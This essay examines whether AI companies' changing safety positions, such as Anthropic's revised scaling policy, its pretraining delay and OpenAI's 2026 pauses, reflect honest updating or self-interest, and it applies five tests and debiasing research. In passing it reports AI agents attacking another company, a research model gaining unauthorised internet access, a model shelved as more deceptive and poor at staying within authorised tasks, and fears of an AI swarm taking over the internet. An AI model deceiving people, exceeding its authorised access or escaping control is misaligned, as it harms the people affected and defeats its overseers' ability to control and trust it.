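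The truth is probably somewhere between the two cases. The warnings came with a fall in AI stocks and an expected delay to OpenAI's share sale, but the slowdown the leaders want would also bind their rivals. A leader's claim that "our models could escape our control" deserves much more weight than "the rules should bind our rivals too" or "we should keep building in the meantime", because the first is awkward to tell investors and the other two are convenient.

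*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported on December 2 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all asked for strict limits on the same day. If each request had a ratio of 1.5, as in the cynical case, three independent requests would raise a listener's confidence to 77%. But companies that speak on the same day may be responding to each other or to the same event, so the three requests may provide little more evidence than one.

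### Mistakes that need no motive

People can also do something harmful together when all of them are unselfish and unbiased. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine several groups that could each carry out the same project alone. Each group wants to go ahead only if the project would be good for everyone, but estimates its value with some random error. The project therefore goes ahead if the most optimistic group thinks it is good, even if it is harmful.

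If a project is harmful and each of N independent groups has a probability p of wrongly judging it good, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With ten groups and a 10% chance of error each, the chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 65%.

Joseph Rotblat, who later left the Manhattan Project, is one of their examples. In 1939 he realised that splitting uranium could produce an explosion of unprecedented power, and he decided to tell no one. Other physicists may have made the same discovery and kept quiet for the same reason. When war broke out, Rotblat changed his mind and told colleagues, which started Britain's atomic bomb project. One person was enough to end the silence, however many others would have kept it. Bostrom and colleagues don't claim to know whether Rotblat's decision to speak was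 a mistake.

AI companies fit the model imperfectly. Their errors are not independent, since Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI and brought many of the same ideas with them. If all ten groups made the same errors, there would be only a 10% chance that any of them went ahead, but in that case all ten would. The model also assumes that the project is equally good or bad whoever carries it out, which companies dispute when they say a less careful rival would otherwise lead. The curse is therefore more relevant to whether anyone should have started building frontier AI than to whether one company should join others that already have.

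Even a company with no bias should discount its own optimism, because a group that goes ahead where others held back is probably the one that overestimated the most. In one version of the model, a group that alone can act should go ahead whenever its estimate is positive. If four groups could act, each should wait until its estimate exceeds zero by at least one standard deviation of the estimation error. The general rule, which Bostrom and colleagues call the principle of conformity, is that people in this situation should become less willing to act alone.

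The rule also applies to blocking. Suppose ten companies must all accept a slowdown that would in fact be good, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it harmful. At least one will block it 65% of the time. A company that is alone in refusing a slowdown should therefore question its judgment as much as one that is alone in building.

The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history does not support the principle of conformity, and points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede this. The objection is serious against conformity as a general rule, but weaker for projects that could end in extinction, because nobody would be left to correct the mistake.

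### Critics have stakes too

People who say racing is dangerous also have something to lose by changing their minds. A campaigner may depend on donors who fear AI, an author may have written a book predicting catastrophe, and a former employee may have given up a fortune to resign. Their friends often agree with them, and some have built their identities around opposing the companies.

Suppose a critic would condemn racing with probability 0.95 if racing raised the risk and 0.8 if racing lowered it. A listener who started at even odds would then become 54% confident that racing raises the risk. After also hearing the interested leader, the listener would be back at 50%. The critic's bias may well be smaller than that of an executive with billions of dollars at stake, but the student debaters came to believe their assigned sides without billions at stake, so nobody should assume the critic's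 bias is zero.

White asks why a match between people's opinions and their backgrounds and interests should matter if they would disagree just as much without it. Worsnip answers that the match suggests both sides have reasoned badly. If company staff mostly think racing helps and professional critics mostly think it doesn't, that is a reason to doubt the confidence of both groups.

Critics may also be too quick to see bias in the companies. Ballantyne reviews research on the "bias blind spot", people's tendency to see more bias in others than in themselves. In one experiment, students who opposed the invasion of Iraq saw self-interest as a bigger influence on the US president's decision to invade than students who supported it did. People judge others by their behaviour but look for their own bias through introspection, which doesn't reveal it.

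Ballantyne compares this to flying a small plane above 10,000 feet, where a lack of oxygen can ruin a pilot's reasoning while it still feels clear. A pilot who knows this shouldn't trust her fuel calculations just because they seem right. She needs an oxygen detector, or some other check that the altitude doesn't affect. The same applies to anyone who feels impartial about Anthropic, whether a critic or an executive.

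Critics are most informative when they say something that doesn't suit them. For example, Zarkesh credits Anthropic with delaying a training run, and this is better evidence of the company's restraint than the same statement from Amodei would be.

### Judging mixed motives

Observers may be too harsh on people who do good and profit from it. In *Tainted Altruism*, Newman and Cain (2014) had participants read about a man who volunteered at a woman's workplace to win her affection. The workplace was a homeless shelter for some participants and a coffee shop for others. On a nine-point scale of morality, the man scored 4.75 for helping at the shelter and 5.62 at the coffee shop, even though his motive was the same.

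In another of their experiments, a shop owner who wanted publicity spent millions of dollars on either a children's hospital or advertising. Participants liked him less when he gave the money to the hospital, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. *The tainted altruism effect* (Alcala, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with 501 Americans and a preregistered plan. The donor scored 5.28 and the advertiser 6.76, a large difference (d = 0.84). Participants also thought the donor was more deceptive.

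Newman and Cain think that a donation that benefits the donor makes people imagine a more selfless one, while an advertisement doesn't make them imagine a donation. Their results fit this explanation. When they reminded participants that the owner who donated could have advertised instead, or that the owner who advertised could have donated, participants preferred the donor. Alcala and colleagues found the same reversal. The harsher judgment of the volunteer also disappeared when participants read about the shelter and the coffee shop side by side.

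A company that says it builds AI for safety and also makes a lot of money may get more criticism than one that says it builds the same models for profit. Some of that criticism is fair, because a company that claims a mission is asking for extra trust. But a critic who thinks worse of Anthropic than of a purely commercial rival should compare what the two companies do.

The comparison with the shop owner is imperfect. His donation helped the hospital whatever his motive, but a company's safety mission may also lead it to build dangerous models faster than it would for profit alone.

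## Testing the companies' changes of position

Since 2018, the main AI companies have explained in charters, policies and essays how they would weigh speed against safety, and they have changed many of those positions. A change is not by itself a sign of bias, because AI has also changed enormously. Outsiders cannot see the leaders' motives, but they can check the publication dates. Five tests help to tell an honest change from a convenient one.

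### The five tests

The timing test is whether a change followed new evidence or new commercial pressure. Dropping a safeguard looks honest if a study has just found it useless, and less honest if a rival has just taken a tenth of the company's customers. The test can mislead because one event may be both evidence and pressure, as when a rival releases a stronger model, and because a large company is seldom far from some commercial event. When Amodei published a long policy essay in June 2026, Anthropic had just filed a draft for its share sale and released a new model, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. In September it faced a strong new rival product, and in November it went public. A critic could have tied almost any safety statement that year to one of these events, so the coincidence is weak evidence.

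The direction test checks whether a company's changes all go the same way. People who weigh evidence fairly can't predict which way the next piece of evidence will move their view, because if they could, they would already have changed it. If five independent changes were each equally likely to tighten or loosen a policy, the chance that all five would loosen it is 1/2⁵, or about 3%. But changes with a common cause aren't independent, and honest beliefs can also move in one direction for a long time. An airline passenger, for example, may grow slightly more confident of a safe landing with every uneventful minute.

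The dropped-premise test is to check whether people still hold a conclusion after its premise no longer applies. The classic case is the scientists who kept building the atomic bomb after Germany's defeat. But there may have been several good reasons for a conclusion all along, and a new reason can be better than the old one.

The same-standard test is whether a company would accept its own excuse from a rival. The company may have a legitimate reason to treat itself differently, since it knows its own safeguards from the inside and can only guess at others', but a company that overrates itself would give the same reason.

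One test of a change of position is whether the company gave up something it wanted. A sacrifice is evidence that its leaders are sincere, but they may still be wrong. The company may have had no choice, or may have presented something it already planned to do as a sacrifice. What it gave up also matters, because people who believe in a mission should find it easier to give up revenue than a lead over competitors.

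### Anthropic's move to the frontier

Amodei writes that by 2016 he was asking himself whether to work in AI at all. He decided that the size of the risk depended on the choices of the people building the technology, so how to build it mattered as much as whether to. Despite his doubts, he co-led the team at OpenAI that developed GPT-2 and GPT-3, as *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate* recounts, and several of Anthropic's other founders worked on those models too. So Anthropic's work on capabilities was not a departure from an earlier policy of abstaining.

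Anthropic started out more reluctant to lead. In a 2023 statement of its views, it said it must make every effort to keep safety research from speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, and the writer Gwern Branwen both came away from talking to Amodei thinking that Anthropic would train frontier models for research but release only second-best ones. Some employees have since described this as a rough strategy of the time and not a promise. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it said advanced the frontier, and many of its later models have done the same.

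In his October 2026 reply to Nathan Calvin, which Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei explains the change by saying he has repeatedly learned that the race to the top is "hugely more effective" when the company practising it is at the frontier. This is a claim about evidence, so the timing test applies, but he doesn't say which events taught him this or when.

One well-documented event suggests that a company can spread a safety practice without being in the lead. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, when its best model was clearly weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4. Within a few months OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks, as Anthropic (2026) notes in announcing the policy's third version. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have now done so. This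 may be the practice that Anthropic has spread most widely, and it did so while behind. Perhaps more burdensome practices spread only from a leader, but to show this Amodei would need an example of one that failed to spread while Anthropic trailed and then spread once it was ahead.

The commercial pressure is much easier to date. ChatGPT's success after November 2022 created a large market for the best model, and a company that trained expensive models but released weaker ones would have struggled to cover its training costs.

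The change also does badly on the dropped-premise test. Anthropic's original reason for building frontier models was that safety researchers needed them, which supports staying close to the front. When the company moved ahead, it still argued for building them but relied more on a different reason, that doing so would push rivals to improve their safety practices. That reason isn't new and may be right, but unlike the original one, it supports the lead Anthropic had just taken.

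Shaya Zarkesh claims that Anthropic went from doubting whether to do capabilities research to regarding progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. The public record supports a move from holding back to leading, but is less clear about self-improvement. Calvin's list includes a figure that Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks, but Amodei wrote in September that self-improvement should be pursued "very carefully, if at all". Zarkesh may be describing a view that staff express inside the company but its chief executive does not express publicly.

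### The pause that Anthropic no longer promises

Anthropic's 2023 scaling policy consisted of if-then commitments. For example, if a model became capable enough to help someone make biological weapons, Anthropic had to have matching safeguards ready. If the safeguards weren't ready, the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

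Version 3.0, published on February 24, 2026, removed the implied pause. It also moved some of the most demanding measures, such as security strong enough to stop states from stealing a model, from Anthropic's own commitments to a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and a roadmap of public safety goals, which it says are not "hard commitments".

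Anthropic gave three reasons. First, its test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but even a large laboratory trial had not established that the risk was high. Second, governments had moved slowly. Third, a single company probably couldn't meet the strictest requirements, since the research organisation RAND considers the highest level of security "currently not possible". The company put more stress on rivals when speaking to journalists. One executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, and Firstpost relays a statement citing "heightened competition".

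Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes the revision mainly as a correction of design flaws. He led it and had pushed for it for about a year. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed the next threshold would have forced a pause that he thought would do the public little good. He therefore felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't think this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable calls, but his account is a rare inside description of the conditions for motivated reasoning, which the safety promise helped create.

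Critics think Anthropic broke its word. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one person writes that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy would hold the company to its commitments even if it later wanted to drop them. Another says people relied on the policy when choosing careers. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who promised what to whom, and that he had written about escape clauses from the beginning. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some outsiders now consider any lab's safety commitments worthless.

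Williams and Freund trace the promise's escape clause from a narrow exception in 2023, for an "extreme emergency" such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe, to a much broader one in the second version. The broader clause let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. Anyone who read the footnotes knew that the promise was conditional, but people who relied on what employees said might not have known.

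Karnofsky says that neither high risk from current models nor a recent realisation about regulation prompted the change. Anthropic's leaders had come to see a reasonable chance of crossing the more demanding thresholds within two years, so the company dropped the promise just as keeping it was about to become difficult, which looks self-interested. But that is also when a badly designed promise begins to do damage, and the pressure Karnofsky felt was new evidence about how the policy worked in practice. We would therefore expect a change at about this time whether Anthropic was avoiding a burden or correcting a bad policy.

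The binding parts of the policy had been loosening before Anthropic dropped the pause in February 2026. In October 2024 it broadened the escape clause and dropped two commitments, one to keep its finances ready for a pause and another to define the tests for each safety level before training models at the level below. In May 2025, a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, it stopped requiring its security to withstand theft by employees who already had access to systems that process the model. These five changes form a pattern, but a modest one. If loosening and tightening were equally likely, five independent changes would all loosen the policy about 3% of the time. But three of these came in a single revision, which leaves three decisions, and those would all loosen it one time in eight. Anthropic also made additions, including reports that cover some models it uses only internally and a promise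 to try to match any rival's more effective safeguards at comparable cost.

The dropped-premise test can also be applied to Anthropic's explanation. If the company gave up the pause because no company can hold back alone, it should want rules that restrain every company. Williams and Freund made this point soon after the change and thought that Anthropic was doing less than its own reasoning required. Since then it has done more. In June Amodei proposed mandatory outside testing of frontier models, with government power to block unsafe releases, according to *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026). Anthropic's largest misstep was sharing with Congress a draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled this better, and in November he wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum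 standard, with states free to go further. An executive who cited collective action only to escape a promise would have had little reason to do all this.

The same-standard test is harder for both critics and defenders of the companies. In April 2025 OpenAI had revised its own safety framework so that it could relax requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Anyone who calls either this clause or Anthropic's version reckless, or defends it, should judge the other the same way. The two clauses also reinforce each other, since each company may loosen its rules when the other does.

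The revision mostly relieved Anthropic of a burden. The company did lose trust, but it could have delayed that by keeping the promise and invoking the escape clause later. Williams and Freund, who at first had a rather negative view of the revision, came to prefer it to that alternative because invoking the clause would have tempted the company to argue that it was adding little risk. They had never thought that Anthropic was likely to pause. The most sensible verdict on version 3.0 seems to be that it revealed how weak the promise already was. The more serious criticism is that in the years before the revision, the company let people believe the promise was strong.

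### From opposing a pause to asking for one

Amodei saw little point in the pause people called for in 2023, because he thought models were too weak to learn from. By September 12, 2026, he wanted the whole industry to slow down. This change towards caution passes the dropped-premise test, since his old objection no longer applied and he stopped making it.

Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Both reasons were new, and anyone could look into them.

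Anthropic was also under new competitive pressure, because OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, nine days before the essay. Astra soon accounted for about 13% of the business AI spending tracked by the payments firm Ramp, against about 8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable, according to 凤凰网's *消息称Anthropic拟于IPO前推出新AI模型，应对OpenAI竞争压力* (2026). A shared limit on the pace of development is attractive to a company that has just fallen behind. But Amodei had already signed the July petition for pacing, as The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reported on July 30. Astra's success may have affected when he published the essay, but it can't explain why he held the view.

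The essay did less well on the test of what Anthropic would give up. A week later, The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) reported that Anthropic was considering releasing a new model to counter Astra's momentum. The essay didn't rule this out, because the only step Anthropic took alone was to let in embedded evaluators. According to The AI Daily Brief's summary, critics of the July petition had already complained that the industry was asking Washington to stop work the industry could stop on its own.

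On November 30, however, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. The delay of at least six weeks was meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He said that no incident had prompted it. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) adds that more than 100 technical employees moved from teams that push the frontier to projects such as alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares had begun trading less than two weeks earlier, so the announcement came too late to help sell them.

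Readers of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a forum post about the announcement, asked whether the pause was real. One suggested that Anthropic might simply have finished pretraining some models and would use the computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would be so egregious that someone inside would expose it. The original training schedule would settle the question, and the embedded evaluators could presumably ask to see it. The transfer of 100 people is harder to explain if the pause was only a natural gap in pretraining.

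Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But even if the delay is real, it puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, by Lifland's estimate. If he is right, Anthropic will have quickly made up most of the lost ground, so both the sacrifice and the gain in safety were smaller than they look. Another commenter on the post noted that OpenAI had lost about as much time that autumn to its own safety problems and that Chinese companies were falling behind, which would also reduce what Anthropic gave up by delaying. Still, Anthropic acted without waiting for a rival to promise the same, which, by its own account of the race, is the hard thing to do.

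Its other voluntary step is smaller than what it asks of the law. In the November essay Amodei outlined legislation with five elements:

1. Companies must assess the risks of their models.
2. Outsiders must test the models and audit the companies.
3. Companies must admit embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit must prevent full recursive self-improvement.
5. Companies must pace the frontier.

He suggests a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic will wait 14 days on its own, as an experiment. The shorter wait is consistent both with fear of losing its lead and with a belief that a long wait is pointless unless everyone joins in.

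People also mean different things by pacing. Amodei means taking adequate time to align and safeguard models, and having outsiders confirm this. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AI above a given capability level is developed in a given place. The second definition is easier to check. It is also harder to satisfy, because a company could meet Amodei's definition and still reach the dangerous capability level on the same day it otherwise would have.

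Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts the whole strategy. He agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that requires a sacrifice, but he thinks the "top" it is racing towards is woefully inadequate and that pursuing it draws others into a race to superintelligence. None of the five tests can settle this, because he disputes whether the plan would work, not whether Amodei believes in it.

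### What would make Anthropic stop

Amodei has promised to stop if Anthropic ceases to believe that AI can be built safely. Taken literally, this condition is very hard to meet. Suppose he is 80% sure that safe AI is possible, and a run of failed alignment experiments lowers this to 40%. He would have serious doubts, but he would not believe that safe AI is impossible. It might also be possible to build AI safely in thirty years but not at the present pace. The belief would then be true, and continuing at that pace would still be a disaster.

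Clear evidence may never arrive either. Karnofsky expects a long "grey zone" in which Anthropic can't make a good case that risks are low or a compelling one that they are high. He also sees a real chance that the company will end up with only "an educated guess" about the danger of very advanced systems. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it should act as though alignment might be extremely hard until it had sufficient evidence otherwise. That rule treats doubt as a reason for restraint, whereas Amodei's promise lets Anthropic continue until it is convinced of the danger.

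The argument about less careful rivals further weakens the promise to stop. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post defends Anthropic by guessing that things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic moves quickly and a 60% chance if someone else does. On those figures, stopping alone would make a good outcome less likely. If bad news lowered them to 50% and 40%, Anthropic would expect a catastrophe half the time, but by the same reasoning it should keep going. It would stop only when it thought itself no better than its rivals. It is hard to see how an executive could follow both this argument and the promise to stop in the same decision.

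According to *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm in corporate*, an appendix to Anthropic's scaling policy requires the company to "delay AI development and deployment as needed" if it has a clear lead but lacks a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. The delay lasts until the company has such an argument or has used up its lead. The post describes a hypothetical case in which meeting this condition costs the company perhaps $2 billion a day in market value, and predicts that staff would choose the cheapest fix. The clause doesn't apply without a lead, and CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects the lead to be under a month when it matters. A full stop is therefore probably most likely to come from outside the company, through a law, an agreement or an accident, for example.

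### OpenAI's charter, its chips and its pauses

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the late stages of AGI development might become a race without time for safety. It promised to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared OpenAI's values, took safety seriously, and came close to AGI first. OpenAI suggested "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

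The charter's commitment is more concrete than Amodei's promise, but OpenAI decides whether a rival qualifies. Its leaders can keep competing as long as they judge that no rival is close enough, careful enough or sufficiently aligned with their values, so they have an incentive to judge rivals harshly. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees who wanted more caution, is the obvious candidate, and there is no public sign that OpenAI has considered assisting it. One could apply the same-standard test by asking OpenAI to rate its own safety practices and Anthropic's on one scale and publish both scores.

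In February 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in the essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* that releasing AI early and often would give society time to adapt to each step. He also thought it safer to reach AGI soon but gradually, partly because there would be less of an overhang of unused computing power. By early 2024 newspapers reported that he was seeking trillions of dollars for chip production, and in January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres.

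Critics saw a reversal, because if scarce chips made it safe to move quickly in 2023, a company that cared about this should not rush to make them plentiful. OpenAI can answer that chips in use are not an overhang, and that it needs them to serve its customers. That reply is fair but incomplete, because a company can switch chips from answering customers' questions to training a new model. OpenAI does badly on the dropped-premise test, because it still concluded that it should move fast while trying to remove a condition that was supposed to make speed safe. It does no better on timing, since ChatGPT's popularity had given it a strong commercial reason to want more chips.

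In 2026 OpenAI moved in the other direction. Axios reported in August that the company was taking a two-week pause from some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a second pause, from September 20 to October 1, when the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Late in September the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had fallen short in alignment tests because it was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

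These decisions pass the timing test easily, since each followed a specific failure. They were also expensive, because Astra was winning business customers at the time. They are stronger evidence than Anthropic's delay in that OpenAI gave up a model that was nearly ready for sale, while Anthropic postponed one it had not started to train. But they are weaker evidence in that a purely commercial company might have done the same. After its agents had attacked another company, OpenAI faced lawsuits and regulators if it carried on as before, and customers don't want a model that deceives them.

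### Musk's pause letter and xAI

On March 22, 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk signed it. He had incorporated xAI in Nevada on March 9, and he announced the company in July.

Musk said he would have liked a pause but did not think it realistic, so he chose to take part. He was still making this argument in October 2026. Critics suspected he wanted his rivals to wait while he caught up.

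Musk was preparing to build before he signed the letter calling for a pause, which counts against the most flattering account, that he decided to build only after the world refused to pause. He could still have been sincere, since a person can want a pause and prepare in case it doesn't happen. But the letter asked him to give up almost nothing. It applied only to systems stronger than GPT-4, which xAI was in no position to train, so if everyone had complied for six months, xAI would have narrowed the gap. Under the same-standard test, the question is whether Musk would have supported a limit set at the level of xAI's own next model. His support for Amodei's proposal in September 2026 is somewhat better evidence of sincerity, because by then he had a frontier company to slow down. A month earlier, he had reportedly told staff that they must build superintelligence first.

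### Google DeepMind's conditional position

Google DeepMind has changed its public position on racing less than the other companies have, or it has said less that it could later contradict. Demis Hassabis supported a pause only if every competitor joined, and Semafor reported around the time of Anthropic's revision that he too had suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. He has therefore promised little that DeepMind would have to do alone, so there is almost nothing to apply the cost test to.

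In February 2025, Google removed from its AI principles a pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms. In the accompanying post, Hassabis and James Manyika gave geopolitical rather than safety reasons, citing global competition for AI leadership and arguing that democracies should lead. The competition was real, but rivals had also begun to accept defence contracts. The change favoured Google's interests, which is a reason to ask what evidence about the dangers of such uses had changed.

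The table below marks a result as "reassuring" if it is more likely when the company changed its mind honestly, and as "worrying" if it is more likely when the wish for speed or profit drove the change. The direction column shows only which way each change went, without a rating, because that test requires a series of changes.

| Case | Timing | Direction | Dropped premise | Same standard | Cost accepted |
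| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic moves to the frontier, 2024 | Worrying | Towards speed | Worrying | Unclear | None |
| Anthropic drops its implied pause, February 2026 | Unclear | Towards speed | Mostly reassuring | Unclear | Some trust |
| Amodei calls for pacing, September 2026 | Mostly reassuring | Towards caution | Reassuring | Reassuring | Small |
| Anthropic delays pretraining, November 2026 | Reassuring | Towards caution | Does not apply | Reassuring | Real, size disputed |
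| OpenAI expands its computing power, from 2024 | Worrying | Towards speed | Worrying | Unclear | None |
| OpenAI pauses training and shelves a model, 2026 | Reassuring | Towards caution | Does not apply | Does not apply | Large, partly forced |
| Musk signs the pause letter and founds xAI, 2023 | Worrying | Towards speed | Unclear | Worrying | None |

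## Checks a company can run on its own reasoning

Staff can see a company's memos, schedules and test results while a decision is still open, whereas outsiders who examine its changes of position work mostly from what it published, usually after the decision. But staff have to check their own reasoning, and warnings about bias seem to do little to correct it. Spamann (2020), in *Extension*, found that law students favoured their assigned side within 40 minutes of getting it. Reminding them to be more neutral when predicting than when arguing made no difference. A company therefore needs procedures that change what people do, preferably before they have made up their minds.

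### Arguing against oneself

Considering the opposite means asking how one would judge the evidence if it pointed the other way. For example, an executive who likes a study showing that rivals copy safety practices would ask whether she would trust its methods if it had found no copying. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, tested this in two experiments, one on how people take in new evidence about social issues and one on how they check their impressions of someone's personality. In both, considering the opposite corrected bias more than telling people to be as fair as possible. An instruction to be fair gives people no reason to change anything if they already think they are being fair.

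The method also helps with anchoring, in which the first number people see pulls their later estimates towards it. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that experts in a real-world setting were less influenced by such a number after listing arguments against it. If the first slide in a strategy meeting puts the nearest rival three months behind, everyone could write down why that figure might be wrong before the discussion starts.

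Listing the weaknesses of one's own case is a more specific version of this check. In the 1997 lawsuit experiment, Babcock and colleagues had half the pairs read that disputants often overlook their own weaknesses, then list the weaknesses in their own case. In those 23 pairs, plaintiffs' guesses of the judge's award averaged $4,676 more than defendants' guesses, about a fifth of the gap in the other pairs. One of the 23 pairs (4%) failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others.

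Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, gave an updated version of the case to 468 law students. Without the exercise of listing their own side's weaknesses, students representing the plaintiff predicted an award about $8,000 higher than students representing the defendant did. With the exercise, that gap disappeared. But when the students said what settlement would be fair, the two sides stayed about $16,000 apart whether or not they had done the exercise. The exercise might therefore help an AI company predict how fast its rivals would move if it slowed down. It might not help the company decide how much risk it may impose on everyone else, which is closer to a question of fairness.

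A similar exercise failed when researchers tried it with practising lawyers. In *Insightful or Wishful*, Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010) asked 481 American lawyers to name a minimum goal for a real case and estimate their chance of achieving it. Some first had to think of reasons why they might fail. Both groups were 64.3% confident on average, and the lawyers achieved their goals in about 57% of cases. Years of experience did not help. Eighteen of the lawyers asked for reasons gave none, and only about 3% of those who answered gave the skill or preparation of a lawyer on either side as their first reason.

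The lawyers may have cared too much about their cases for a short exercise to affect them. They may also have known the weaknesses already, whereas the students had only just read the file. Both explanations would apply to AI executives, who have heard the objections to racing many times. It might help to have someone else write the list and to make the executive say how much each weakness should lower her confidence.

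Other methods have had modest effects. Jeklic (2023), in *Can you trust your lawyer's call?*, found that claimants' advisers expected awards 69% higher than defendants' advisers did. Three methods reduced the bias but did not eliminate it: warning people about it, having them take the other side's perspective, and having them make a second estimate as if the first were wrong. Tangen, Saeri and colleagues reviewed 54 randomised trials of training against bias in educational settings, with 10,941 participants, and found a small average benefit (g = 0.26), enough for the average trained person to do better than about 60% of untrained people. That benefit makes inexpensive training worthwhile, but it is too small to justify trusting an executive's reasoning because she has been trained.

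### Answering to someone before deciding

Having to explain a decision can make people think harder, or just make them better at defending what they already wanted to do. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed research on when accountability reduces bias, has no effect on it or makes it worse. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist, later told Beck (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. Accountability helps when people know before deciding that they will have to answer to an audience they respect, whose views they don't know. They must also feel no pressure to justify what they have said or done before.

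People held accountable for a decision have to anticipate objections from every side if they don't know what their audience thinks and haven't already committed themselves. When they know the audience's views, they can simply agree with them. People who have already committed themselves tend to defend the commitment, and *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) cites evidence that accountability can make them stick more firmly to a failing course.

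These conditions are hard to meet in an AI company. Everyone knows roughly what the chief executive thinks about racing, and the chief executive has defended that view in public for years. This kind of accountability is therefore more likely to help with a new question, such as how long to test a particular model, than with whether the company should exist. The company could draw a panel by lot from respected outsiders and staff on other projects, and have the executive present the options to the panel before saying which one she prefers. It would need to change the panel's members often, because people would soon learn the members' views.

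Accountability can also lead managers to emphasise what the people they answer to will accept, which is not always the most accurate information. Brown (1999), in *Do the Right Thing*, found this in a simulated meeting with advertising agency staff. An executive who answers mainly to investors might focus mostly on the risk of falling behind.

Reviewers have one less reason to approve a launch if their pay doesn't depend on it. If a reviewer owns $2 million of the company's shares and a launch would raise the share price by 5%, approving it is worth $100,000 to her. The company could pay her a fixed salary, have her hold a broad investment fund instead of its shares, and guarantee her job for several years.

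Reviewers whose pay does not depend on a launch can still be biased. INFORMS's *Accountability Keeps Decisions More Honest –Sometimes– Says Study of Two Professions* (2000) describes an experiment in which auditors and salespeople both distorted new information in favour of whichever option was already ahead. Accountability reduced this distortion only among the salespeople, and only to a limited extent. Reviewers should therefore read the evidence before they hear what the launch team recommends. A reviewer who gains nothing from a launch may also be too cautious, because she will take the blame for a disaster but get no credit for a useful product. To detect both kinds of error, the company can keep a record of approved launches that caused harm and blocked models that later turned out to be safe.

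### Changing the direction or the name

Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the reversal test in a 2006 paper on bias towards the status quo. If someone thinks changing a quantity in one direction would be bad, the test is to ask them about a change in the other direction. If they think that would be bad too, they are claiming the present level is about the best possible, and they should be able to explain why.

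If an executive says that developing AI 20% more slowly would make the world less safe, the company can ask her whether developing it 20% faster would make the world safer. If she says no, she believes that the current pace, which chip deliveries and investors have produced, happens to be the safest. She may have a reason, such as that the company has built its safety testing around that pace. But an executive who always thinks faster is safer would pass this test, so it detects attachment to the current pace better than it detects a bias towards speed.

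A variation works better for her. If a chip shortage delayed every company by six months, would she want to undo the delay for the sake of safety? If she would welcome the extra time, she has no safety objection to six months of slower progress, only an objection to slowing down alone. Bostrom and Ord's test is a philosophical argument, without experiments showing that executives who use it decide better.

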